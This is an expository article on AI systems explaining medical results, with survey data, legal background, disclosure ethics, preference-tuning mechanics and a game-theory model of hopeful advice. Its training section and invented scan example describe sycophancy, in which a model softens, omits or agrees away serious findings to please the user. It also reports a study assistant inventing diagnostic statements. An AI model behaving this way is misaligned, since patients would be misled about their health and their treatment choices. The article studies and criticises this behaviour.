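# Honest explanations of medical information by AI systems: incentives, calibration, trust and patient understanding

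## Why patients and families ask AI systems to explain medical information

Clinicians write medical records mainly for other clinicians. A laboratory or scan report is full of abbreviations, reference ranges and stock phrases that few patients have learned, and patients in the United States can often read it before anyone has explained it to them. Many now turn to an explaining system, an AI system that tells a patient or family member in plain language what a result, diagnosis, treatment or prognosis means. They hope to close an information gap, the difference between what the record and the medical evidence support and what the patient or family believes.

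Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, Wisconsin, had routine blood work in July 2025. WBHM's *Lab results confusing?*, a story from the newsroom KFF Health News, tells what followed. A phone alert told her the same day that her results were online. Her doctor wrote the next day that overall the tests were fine, but the report listed an elevated carbon dioxide value and a "low anion gap" (a figure that laboratories calculate from the salts in the blood), so she wrote back to ask about them. While she waited she gave the results to Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic. Its answer contained nothing alarming, and she was not anxious. After four weeks and a couple more messages, her doctor ordered a repeat and an extra test that Miller had suggested, and both came back normal. (Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical* describes Miller's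 result as an imaging study, so either there were two episodes or one of the accounts is wrong.)

Miller already had her doctor's assessment when she opened Claude, but not an explanation of two values that seemed to contradict it. The case is weak evidence that such systems work, because her results were normal and a reassuring answer would have been right even if the reasoning behind it was poor.

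### How results reach patients before an explanation does

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. The rules implementing this ban took effect in April 2021. Before then, hospitals had often delayed patients' access to test results. *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used to delay posting results to its patient portal (the website or app where patients see their records), with the length of the delay depending on how sensitive and complex the test was. In January 2021 it ended all these delays for adults.

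The law does not require hospitals to publish test results unasked, although press accounts tend to describe it as an order to post everything at once. Under *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), hospitals are expected to respond in a timely way once a patient asks. A hospital policy of holding laboratory results for any length of time so that a clinician can review them first is likely to count as interference, and the exception for preventing harm does not cover it. A patient may also agree on a delay with the provider, for instance until the clinician has looked at the result, and ONC takes such an agreement into account. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) notes that many organisations reacted to the law by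 releasing results as soon as they are available.

Several states have made exceptions for the worst news. Kentucky holds pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show a malignancy, and tests that could reveal genetic markers, for 72 hours unless the provider releases them sooner, according to Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025). Virginia adopted a similar 72-hour window in April 2026, according to *Virginia's EHR law*, a notice from the College of American Pathologists (CAP). CAP's *Texas mandates EHR delays for release of sensitive test results* also lists Texas, Montana and Tennessee as states with exceptions. The federal default remains in place because a deregulatory rule of October 2026 left the information-blocking provisions fully in force, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*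 (2026). A privacy rule announced in November 2026 goes further, cutting the deadline for answering a patient's record request from 30 days to 15 and covering delivery through personal health apps, according to National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026).

CBS News' *Colorado lawmaker says some news should come from a doctor* quotes Lisa Frizell, a Colorado state senator with breast cancer whose experience supports the argument for delaying the release of test results. She opened her portal one night, alone, and read that a bone scan showed metastasis (spread of the cancer) in a vertebra. She panicked and searched online. Her doctor called the next day, and follow-up tests found that the spot was not cancer. Frizell then sponsored a bill to give doctors three days to reach the patient first, which the state Senate passed. A delay would have spared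 her the night alone, but the report would still have been wrong, and an explanation that only put the radiologist's words into plain English would have frightened her just as much.

In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of 8,139 people at four US academic medical centres, 96% preferred to get test results immediately, even if their clinician had not yet seen them. Some worried more after abnormal results. Patients are therefore likely to keep wanting explanations outside clinic hours.

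### How many people ask

The newest national figures, from June 2026, are in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 20% said they use chatbots to help understand lab results, 22% to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 34% for at least one of eight health reasons. About half of adults use chatbots, and 39% of those users ask about lab results (detailed tables, Pew Research Center, 2026).

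KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, got nearly the same result a few months earlier with a differently worded question. It polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 19% had used AI in the past year to get explanations of tests, lab results or diagnoses. A later poll by KFF (2026), published in June, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

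The immediate release of test results only partly explains why people ask AI systems about medical information. Among people who had used AI for health, KFF found that 28% cited getting test results before they could discuss them with a provider as a major reason. More (65%) wanted a quick answer, 19% could not afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Without a chatbot, people in the last two groups may get no explanation at all.

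Neither of these surveys separates out relatives who ask on a patient's behalf. In the Pew Research Center survey, use fell with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Serious results are concentrated among older people, so the typical user is probably reading an easier report than the ones that cause most harm when misread. Although 95% of chatbot health users told Pew that the information was at least somewhat helpful, most of them had no way to check it.

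### Three kinds of explaining system

The simplest kind is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. It works only from what the patient types or uploads, so it cannot take last year's scan into account if the patient leaves it out. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% (13% of all adults) told KFF that they had given a tool personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes.

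Some consumer health products can connect directly to a user's medical records. OpenAI announced one in January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and began rolling it out to all US users aged 18 and over on 23 July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can link Apple Health and records from supported US hospital systems, and the system can then compare a new result with earlier ones. This helps because a doctor would also want to know whether an abnormal value is new. But OpenAI warns that connected records can be incomplete or out of date, which adds a new source of error. TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps* also mentions Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare as another medical version of a general product.

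General chatbots and health products are becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI found that early users held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated health space, so it now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. The company says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, on topics ranging from exercise routines to lab results.

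The third kind sits inside a hospital's own systems, where a clinician may read the text before the patient does. WBHM reports that Stanford Health Care launched an assistant that drafts interpretations of tests and lab results for its physicians to send. Not every hospital tool includes this review. TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* describes healthcare organisations putting chatbots similar to OpenAI's into their patient portals. A patient who sees the hospital's logo above a chat window could easily assume that a doctor has reviewed each answer. In a Pew Research Center survey, 80% of adults said a provider should tell them if it uses AI to explain lab results.

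### How a language model learns to answer

All of these products run on large language models. Miller told Scientific American that hers is "just following up words that were probable." This fairly describes the first stage of training but leaves out the later ones.

In the first stage, developers train the model to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Whenever the model gives the actual continuation a low probability, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that continuation more probable. To predict medical text well, a model has to learn a great deal of medicine, for instance that a lung nodule with spiky edges raises the suspicion of cancer. It also learns how people comfort a frightened friend. Training on prediction alone does not prioritize either of these patterns when a patient asks a question.

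Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and follow this with preference tuning, which is training towards answers that people, or a model of their ratings, prefer. In the standard version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. If answers A and B get scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

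$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The score predicts rater approval, so accuracy raises it only to the extent that raters notice accuracy and care about it. A rater who has not read the scan report, or could not interpret it, will not notice that an answer left out the most serious finding. Developers can reduce this problem by involving experts. For example, OpenAI has hundreds of physicians write realistic health scenarios and detailed rubrics for grading answers, and uses them to measure its models.

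A model that has learned a fact can therefore still fail to report it faithfully. Suppose a model is given an exam question about what a spiculated (spiky-edged) lung nodule suggests, and it correctly answers that cancer is a leading concern. A patient then pastes in a report with the same finding and adds, "I'm sure it's nothing, right?" The model's weights are the same in both conversations, but the second prompt resembles situations in which people offer comfort, and raters may have favoured comforting answers in such cases. The model can therefore give a much softer answer even though it has the relevant medical knowledge. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the general tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. More medical training data would help fill gaps in what a model has learned, but would not by itself fix this tendency.

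### One scan report, explained badly in both directions

An invented example makes the possible errors easier to tell apart. A 62-year-old former smoker has a CT scan of the chest, and this appears in her portal on a Friday evening:

> New 14 mm spiculated nodule in the right upper lobe, not present on the scan two years ago. Suspicious for primary lung cancer. Recommend PET-CT and tissue sampling. 6 mm low-density lesion in the liver, too small to characterise, probably a cyst.

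An honest disclosure is an explanation that gives the reader accurate beliefs about what matters for their decisions, including what is uncertain, to the extent that they want to know. In this case, an AI system might explain that the scan found a new spot in the right lung, and that its appearance makes the radiologist concerned about lung cancer. It might add that the scan can't show whether the spot is cancer, and that the way to find out is through the recommended tests, a second type of scan and a tissue sample. It might also explain that the spot in the liver is probably harmless, and that the next step is to call the ordering doctor on Monday to arrange the tests.

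Misleading reassurance leaves the reader more hopeful than the evidence warrants. The crudest form is a false statement, such as "Your scan shows no sign of cancer" when the scan does show signs. Anyone who compares it with the report can catch the error.

An omission is harder to catch. The system could explain what a nodule is, add that most small lung nodules are harmless, and stop there. Both statements are true, but the second describes small nodules in general, and the reader is a former smoker whose nodule is new, fairly large and spiky. If the system leaves out those details and the recommendation for a tissue sample, she applies reassuring odds that don't fit her case.

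A softly worded explanation can include every finding and still mislead. For example, a patient might be told, "The radiologist noticed a small area in your lung and would like a closer look, just to be on the safe side." This mentions the follow-up, but "on the safe side" makes it sound like a formality, so she may delay the appointment by a month or two.

In the last route, the patient offers her own explanation. She writes that she had pneumonia in the spring, so this must be the scar. The system replies that infections do often leave scars and that her explanation makes sense. But the radiologist's leading concern was cancer, so the system has agreed with a mistaken belief, or at least agreed far more confidently than the report allows. It might have given a better answer to a patient who asked the same question without suggesting a cause.

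A comforting answer can be accurate. The Straits Times' *Doctors, this is why our patients are using ChatGPT*, an essay by a physician, mentions a man with a highly curable cancer who asks a chatbot every week whether it can be cured. A hopeful answer soothes him and is correct.

False alarm is the opposite error, an explanation that worries the reader more than the evidence warrants. A system could write from the same report, "The scan found lesions in your lung and your liver, which can mean that cancer has spread." That is true in general but badly misleading here, because the radiologist thought the liver lesion was probably a cyst. The patient would spend the weekend believing she has advanced cancer. "You have lung cancer" would also be a false alarm, because the report supports only a suspicion of cancer, which no tissue test has yet confirmed.

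Scientific American reports that a 75-year-old Seattle man died from a treatable leukaemia after he reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication.

A single answer can understate the seriousness of a lung nodule and overstate that of a liver finding. WBHM describes a Colorado study in which ChatGPT's summaries of radiology reports sometimes overemphasised findings and sometimes underemphasised them. Making all of a system's answers more alarming or more reassuring would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

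## What patients and families want to be told, and who decides

An honest explanation should tell readers only as much as they want to know. This limit needs justification because it is easy to abuse. For much of the twentieth century, American doctors assumed that patients with cancer would rather not be told, and seldom checked.

### How doctors came to tell patients they had cancer

In 1961 Donald Oken published a survey of physicians at a Chicago hospital, 90% of whom preferred not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Even those who did tell often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy", according to Tomori, Angelos and Bennett in *Communication*, a short history of the subject. The doctors attributed their policy to experience, but their other answers suggested that they had decided beforehand, for emotional and personal reasons. Such experience might include a case like one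 described by a physician in an earlier Philadelphia survey, whose patient seemed healthy until he learned that he had cancer, then lost interest in life and declined rapidly until he died. But cancer also kills patients who are never told, and a doctor who tells nobody cannot compare their outcomes with those of patients who know.

In a 1950 study, 89% of 100 cancer patients and 82% of 100 people without known cancer said they wanted to know if they had cancer. Americans were less sure about telling somebody else. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites polls for the American Cancer Society that asked whether a doctor should tell a person who has cancer. In 1948, 63% gave a clear yes, and in 1962, 60% did. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits the attitude of many relatives today, who want the truth for themselves but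 doubt that a sick family member could bear it.

By the late 1970s doctors had changed their minds. In *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979) sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 (38%) who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer. The response rate was low, and what doctors say they prefer may not be what they do at the bedside. But no plausible bias would account for a change this large.

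The staff again named clinical experience as the main reason for their policy. Two groups of doctors had now drawn opposite conclusions from experience, and Novack and colleagues complained that both relied on emotional conviction instead of properly designed studies. The reversal is therefore good evidence that medical norms changed, but it doesn't establish whether the change helped patients.

### Prognosis is still a problem

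Doctors who tell patients their diagnosis may still avoid talking about how long they have to live. The legal scholar George Annas cites a 1982 national survey in which 96% of Americans wanted to be told if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they would live if their type of cancer usually caused death in under a year. Only 13% of physicians said they would give a patient with advanced lung cancer a straight statistical prognosis. Another 28% said they would tell the patient they couldn't predict how long he or she would live, but would stress that most people live no longer than a year.

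Doctors often don't know how long a terminally ill patient will live. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They later compared 468 predictions, from 343 doctors, with the dates of death. They counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor expected. By that measure, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

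On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. This average exaggerates the typical error, because a patient who dies after two days when the doctor expected thirty contributes a ratio of 15. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the medians for the same study, and the error is still large: doctors predicted 77 days and patients lived 24. The doctors gave these estimates to researchers, so they had no obvious reason to soften them.

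Some doctors soften their prognoses when they talk to patients. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis compared the survival times that doctors expected for 326 cancer patients with those they would tell the patients. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* reports a tendency to exaggerate survival times, which adds an intentional error to the unintentional error in the doctors' own estimates. The researchers thought that these doctors "may imagine they are being kind."

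Clinicians' survival estimates can be too short as well as too long, so making every estimate gloomier would be a mistake. In the systematic review, the median prediction was too long in thirteen studies and too short in five. In one of those five, clinicians predicted 25 days and patients lived 111. A larger and more recent study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, followed 1,833 patients with incurable cancer. When doctors and nurses agreed on whether a patient had days, weeks, or months or more to live, they were right 61.9% of the time. An AI system that accurately relays a clinician's estimate will also relay any error in it.

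Patients can also misunderstand facts their doctors are sure of. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for newly diagnosed lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. At that stage chemotherapy may ease symptoms and add weeks or months of life, but it will not cure the cancer. A few months after diagnosis, interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Among those with lung cancer, 69% gave an answer other than "not at all likely", as did 81% of those with colorectal cancer.

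This test is strict because it counted both "a little likely" and "don't know" as wrong. Some patients may also have known the truth and preferred to give a stranger a hopeful answer. Results from other studies differ widely. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, only 21% of patients (nine people) expected a cure. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a study of advanced lung cancer, 78% of patients put the chance of a cure above 50%, compared with 21% of oncologists. The size of the information gap depends on the question, but the gap appears in all of these studies.

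Weeks and colleagues also found that patients who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication had nearly twice the odds of a mistaken belief about cure (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72) compared with those who scored them below 80 out of 100. They had no recordings of the conversations. Hopeful doctors may earn better ratings, or hopeful patients may rate everyone more highly. Either way, a patient's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor sign that they understood it, which matters when developers judge an AI system's explanations by how much users like them.

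### Whether patients should hear everything

The best argument for full disclosure is that patients use what they are told to make decisions. Weeks and colleagues cite studies in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but would refuse the same treatment if it would substantially prolong their lives but not cure them. Patients who wrongly believe a treatment could cure them may therefore choose it when they would otherwise refuse.

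In a commentary published with Christakis and Lamont's paper, the doctor Julia Smith describes treating a woman in her sixties with metastatic breast cancer who came into hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith was optimistic about reversing it and, trying not to scare her, did not bring up resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock and ended up on a breathing tube in intensive care. Her husband was devastated, and angry that she had received such treatment. Smith concluded that her wish to be optimistic had prolonged the woman's dying.

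Cases like this support telling people anything relevant to a choice they face. They give much less support to volunteering a survival figure to someone whose decisions don't depend on it and who has said he'd rather not hear it.

In *On Telling Patients the Truth*, Lipkin mentions a man who wanted the truth about his health unless it was cancer. He had spent two years watching his mother die of it and felt he couldn't take that diagnosis. If medical information belongs to the patient, it seems he should be free to refuse it, which is the core of the case for a right not to know. But he might have a cancer that surgeons could remove. Refusing information is sensible only if he knows roughly what he could lose by it, so the right is most convincing when the information wouldn't change what he does. He must also be able to change his mind later.

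Few people seem to want this protection. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98.1% of patients said they would want to be informed even of a terminal illness. Most were presumably imagining the situation, and some might feel differently once they were in it. In the same survey, 14.7% of the physicians thought that terminally ill patients would want only their families informed, or would not want to know at all. This is a reason to doubt Lipkin's belief that good physicians can usually tell what a patient wants.

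Other doctors think withholding bad news can be kind, regardless of whether the patient would want to know. *Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information* surveyed 164 physicians in Amman. The answers of those who were not always truthful with patients suggested that they considered nondisclosure ethical and good for patients' physical and mental health. This position has some merit, since bad news hurts immediately and knowing about an untreatable disease may bring little benefit. Economists have built formal models of a caring expert who withholds information for this reason, and informed consent law makes a narrow exception for disclosures that would do harm.

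Someone who withholds information out of kindness rarely learns whether the patient would have coped with it. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* acknowledges that prognostic information may distress people, but cites evidence that skilful clinicians can help them absorb it without losing hope. Patient portals have also made information hard to withhold. An AI system has even less basis than a doctor for judging how a patient would cope, because it has only what the person has typed.

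These arguments suggest that such a system should tell readers what bears on a decision they face now, and offer the rest without pressing it on them. If a reader doesn't want to know something, that is a reason to leave it unsaid, but never to say something false.

### Leaving a fact out and creating a false belief

Not volunteering a fact usually leaves the other person's beliefs unchanged. Miklos Arato, who had pancreatic cancer, never asked his doctors how long he might live. They assumed he didn't want to discuss it and feared that survival statistics would take away his hope, so they didn't give him any statistics. His family sued after his death, and the California Supreme Court ruled for the doctors in 1993. Tomori and colleagues nevertheless consider the doctors' conduct paternalistic, because they had guessed at his wishes.

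Leaving something out can also create a false belief if the listener expects the speaker to mention anything serious. A patient who asks "Is there anything to worry about in this report?" and gets a list of harmless findings will conclude that there is nothing else. The list is much less misleading if it ends with "The report also covers how this disease usually progresses, and I can go through that now, later or not at all," because the patient then knows that something was left out and how to get it. A useful test is whether the patient, on learning the omitted fact, could fairly complain that the answer had misled her.

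The case for an outright comforting lie is probably strongest for people who can no longer use the truth. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open language models an example. A woman with severe dementia, in the last days of her life, wakes up terrified each morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The researchers asked each model whether this was right, using three wordings that all appealed to duty. They then turned the answers into logical statements, compared them in pairs, and judged that seven of the nine pairs conflicted. When the wordings appealed to consequences instead, only one of nine pairs conflicted.

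The numbers are tiny, and one of the conflicts the researchers describe seems to be more a difference in emphasis than a contradiction. The models are also far weaker than current chatbots. The experiment is more useful as a way to check systems that explain medical information, since a relative who gets one answer can easily reword the request and try again.

### Asking how much someone wants to know

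Clinicians have a simple routine, known as "ask, tell, ask", for finding out what a patient wants. They ask what the patient already understands and would like to know. They tell them one piece of information in plain words, then ask what the patient made of it and what they want to hear next. (The last step is close to teach-back, in which patients repeat the information in their own words.)

SPIKES, which Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000, is a fuller protocol for breaking bad news. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotions, and strategy and summary. The doctor finds a private place and enough time, asks what the patient believes about the illness, and asks how much detail they would like. The doctor gives the news only after this invitation, starting with a short warning that it is bad and then explaining it in small pieces without jargon. The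 doctor responds to the patient's feelings before planning what happens next. A patient who declines to hear the details still gets a plan and an offer to talk later.

Approaches to disclosure varied significantly before SPIKES. Relias Media's *Oncologists’ Attitudes Toward and Practices in Giving Bad News* summarises this finding from a questionnaire that Baile and colleagues gave to physicians at a 1999 cancer conference.

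An AI system that explains medical information can copy parts of these routines. Someone who pastes in a scan report has asked for an explanation of the scan but may not want an estimate of how long they will live, so it makes sense to check before giving one. But if the system asks "How much would you like to know?" only when the news is bad, the question reveals that the news is bad. To avoid this, it would have to ask everyone, ideally before it reads the report, and many people with normal results would find that a nuisance. Asking can also become a way of stalling when a patient has already said what she wants to know, for example by writing "Is it cancer?"

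A patient who keeps asking the same question may not be looking for more facts. Helen Ouyang, an emergency physician, wrote an essay in The Straits Times about a man who kept asking a chatbot about his curable cancer. When a patient repeats a question, she now tries to listen for the reason behind it.

There is a little evidence on whether patients will discuss such things with a machine. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tried a voice assistant called ED GOAL-AI with 55 older patients in an emergency department. A serious illness conversation is a structured talk about a patient's goals and values, which helps clinicians choose treatments the patient would want. The assistant asked five questions, including what patients understood about their medical problems, what a good day looked like,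 and what would matter most if time became short. Its instructions prohibited any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment.

Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, which took 4.5 minutes on average, and 52 rated the assistant "completely respectful". On a five-point scale of feeling heard and understood, patients gave the assistant 4.25 and gave their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference.

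In one conversation the assistant made up diagnostic statements despite the ban, and in two it got stuck repeating questions. The team traced these faults to a bug in how the software stored the conversation, and saw no more of them after fixing it. In several early encounters, when seriously ill patients became tearful, the assistant answered with phrases like "I completely understand". Clinicians learn not to say this, because it implies an experience the speaker hasn't had.

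Research staff stayed with every patient, and 35 of the 55 qualified for the study by age rather than serious illness. The results are therefore encouraging about having an assistant ask patients questions, at least with a person close by. They provide almost no evidence about having it give bad news, which it was never supposed to do.

### When the reader is a relative

Parents usually make medical decisions for a young child, so they need the information that an adult patient would need. They also have less justification for refusing it, because the child is the one who suffers if they decide in ignorance. An adult patient in the United States can sign a durable power of attorney for health care, which names someone to decide for them once they no longer can. But a son named in this document has no special say over what his father hears while the father can still decide for himself.

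Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, tested explanations meant for parents. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, the assessment and plan sections from two consecutive daily notes on each of 50 patients in a paediatric cardiac intensive care unit. They asked it for summaries of six to eight sentences at a US grade 6 to 8 reading level. Two cardiologists and two parents of heart patients then rated each summary on four-point scales, with the original note beside it.

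Parents rated the summaries between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness, while physicians rated them 2.97, a statistically significant difference. Physicians rated accuracy at 3.19 and completeness at 3.04. Parents found some of the summaries very helpful even though physicians thought them unhelpful.

Han and colleagues conclude that evaluations without parents may underestimate the value of such summaries. The parents are at least as likely to have overestimated it. None of them had a medical background, so they could easily have missed an important omission even with the note in front of them, and nobody tested what they had understood. The text was also at a grade level of 10.6, well above the level requested. The parents were reading about other people's children, so their ratings are a weak guide to how a frightened parent would read about their own.

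Relatives sometimes ask a doctor to withhold information from a patient. In *Breaking bad news*, Tse, Chong and Fok (2004) write that many Chinese families object to telling a dying patient the truth and that doctors often follow their wishes. Yet in a population study in Hong Kong, most people wanted the information. Tse and colleagues argue that Chinese views on autonomy and on avoiding harm do not justify withholding the truth.

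Preferences differ between groups. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean American and Mexican American participants were more likely than African American and European American participants to favour a family-centred model of medical decisions. But people can want to know their diagnosis and still be willing to leave decisions to others. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues surveyed 246 voters in Tokyo for *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (2004). Among those who wanted full and immediate disclosure of a diagnosis, 69.6% would still go along with the doctor's discretion and 66.1% with a family member's decision.

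A system that guessed a user's wishes from their name or language would therefore often be wrong. The 1995 study recommends that physicians ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave both to their families. A patient who says "Talk to my daughter about it" has chosen to let her control the information, but he has made no such choice if she has it withheld from him without asking.

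Sometimes a relative wants to know more than the patient does. A wife who has to arrange leave from work may need a rough idea of how long her husband has to live, while he would prefer not to hear it. A clinician can ask his permission to speak to her separately. An AI system can tell her how the disease usually progresses, but if she uploads his records, it can't reliably check that he agreed. Relatives are also not always more realistic than patients. In the small study of palliative chemotherapy, 21% of patients and 36% of family caregivers expected a cure.

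### A daughter asks for a softer version

Suppose a 71-year-old man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and must decide next week whether to start chemotherapy. His oncologist has written that the treatment cannot cure him but may give him more time and ease his symptoms. She adds that about one in ten people in his situation die within three months, half live longer than a year, and one in ten live longer than three years. (Oncologists can do this fairly well. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, found that such worst-case, typical and best-case estimates were well calibrated for 102 patients with incurable cancer.)

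His daughter pastes the letter into an AI system and asks for a simple version to show him. She wants it to leave out how long he may live and to say that the chemotherapy should clear the cancer, because she thinks he will give up if he knows his prognosis.

The system could do what she asks and write, "The doctors have a strong treatment that should clear the cancer." He would then go into next week's decision wrong about the fact that matters most to it, and might accept months of side effects he would otherwise refuse. His daughter would also be in trouble as soon as he learned the truth, either from his patient portal or by asking the oncologist when he'd be cured.

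Or it could refuse to leave anything out: "The treatment can't cure your cancer. Half of people in your situation die within about a year." This is accurate, but he hasn't asked for figures. Without the rest of the estimate, he may also take a year as a deadline and be needlessly alarmed, when he could live for three. His daughter would probably edit the message herself or try another chatbot rather than show it to him.

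A better answer would leave out the false sentence and do the rest of what she asked. It might tell her father, "The treatment can't get rid of the cancer for good. It may help you live longer and feel better, but it has side effects, so it's worth asking your doctor what to expect. Your doctor can also tell you how much time people in your situation usually have. Some people want to know that and some don't, and you can ask whenever you like." The system would tell the daughter that it has left out the figures but won't promise a cure, because her father is about to choose a treatment. It could suggest that she ask him how much he wants to hear and whether he would like her to handle the details.

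This answer also has problems. The father hasn't asked whether the cancer is curable either, and the system tells him only because of the decision he faces. If he had already turned down chemotherapy, or asked his daughter to decide for him, there would be less reason to volunteer it. But the system would have to rely on her account of that, and it can't control what she does with the text. She could also start a new conversation without the letter and ask for an encouraging note to a father who is about to begin chemotherapy that will clear his cancer, and the system couldn't know the note was false.

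## Why an expert who cares about a patient's feelings withholds bad news

The daughter who wanted a softer letter for her father had nothing to gain from misleading him, and a doctor who avoids giving a prognosis usually doesn't either. *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) uses game theory to model an expert who is perfectly kind and clear-headed. She still gives misleading advice, so clumsiness or cowardice need not be the cause. Her patients end up with worse health and less hope on average than if she had ignored their feelings.

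### A doctor with no interests of her own

A doctor knows a patient's diagnosis and the patient doesn't. Kőszegi represents the diagnosis by a number $s$ between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), which is also the health the patient can expect with the right treatment. There are two treatments. Aggressive treatment, written $t=1$, suits a cancer patient with a reasonable hope of survival. Palliative care, written $t=0$, suits a patient in the terminal stage. The wrong choice costs him some health, $l(s,t)$, so his health turns out to be

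$$h(s,t) = s - l(s,t)$$

The patient cares about this outcome, and also about how he feels while he waits for it. Economists call the second part anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from what they believe about their future. His total utility is

$$U = w\,E[h] + (1-w)\,h(s,t)$$

Here $E[h]$ is the health the patient expects after talking to the doctor (his hope, for short), and $w$ is the weight he puts on it, between 0 and 1. The doctor wants to maximise the same thing.

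Much of a prognosis is judgement, so the expert can't prove what she saw and can only tell the patient about it. Kőszegi shows that what she says then conveys nothing beyond a recommendation. Suppose she could recommend palliative care either cheerfully or grimly. She would always do it cheerfully, because that leads to the same treatment and makes the patient feel better, and patients would learn that her cheerfulness was no sign of a better prognosis.

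Even a doctor who cares only about health has a reason to manage a patient's feelings, because fear can worsen the patient's sleep or put him off his treatment. Kőszegi notes that the main results hold for an expert who prefers to convey better news for any reason. An AI system that gets higher ratings for comforting answers would also fit that description, whether or not it cares about patients.

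### Why she recommends the hopeful treatment too often

Let $L(s) = l(s,1) - l(s,0)$ be the extra health a patient loses by choosing aggressive treatment over palliative care. This loss is large when the prognosis is terrible, shrinks as the prognosis improves, and reaches zero at some prognosis $s^*$. A doctor who cared only about health, and whose patients' health didn't depend on their mood, would switch from recommending palliative care to recommending aggressive treatment at $s^*$.

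Now let $A_1$ be the patient's hope after she recommends aggressive treatment, and $A_0$ his hope after she recommends palliative care. For a patient with diagnosis $s$, the hopeful recommendation adds $w(A_1 - A_0)$ to his utility through his feelings and takes away $(1-w)L(s)$ through his health. She gives it whenever the gain is larger than the loss. Because $L(s)$ falls as $s$ rises, she gives it to everyone above some cutoff $c$, where the two are equal:

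$$w(A_1 - A_0) = (1-w)L(c)$$

Kőszegi proves that in any equilibrium where the expert's advice is useful, this cutoff lies below $s^*$. If it were at $s^*$, the patients who heard the hopeful recommendation would all have better prospects than the rest. The left side would then be positive and the right side zero, so the expert would do better by also giving the hopeful recommendation to patients slightly below $s^*$. Patients between $c$ and $s^*$ therefore get aggressive treatment when palliative care would suit them better.

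We can illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers. Suppose every prognosis between 0 and 1 is equally likely, $L(s) = 2(\tfrac12 - s)$, only the wrong treatment causes a loss, and $w = \tfrac13$. Aggressive treatment is right for the half of patients with better prognoses.

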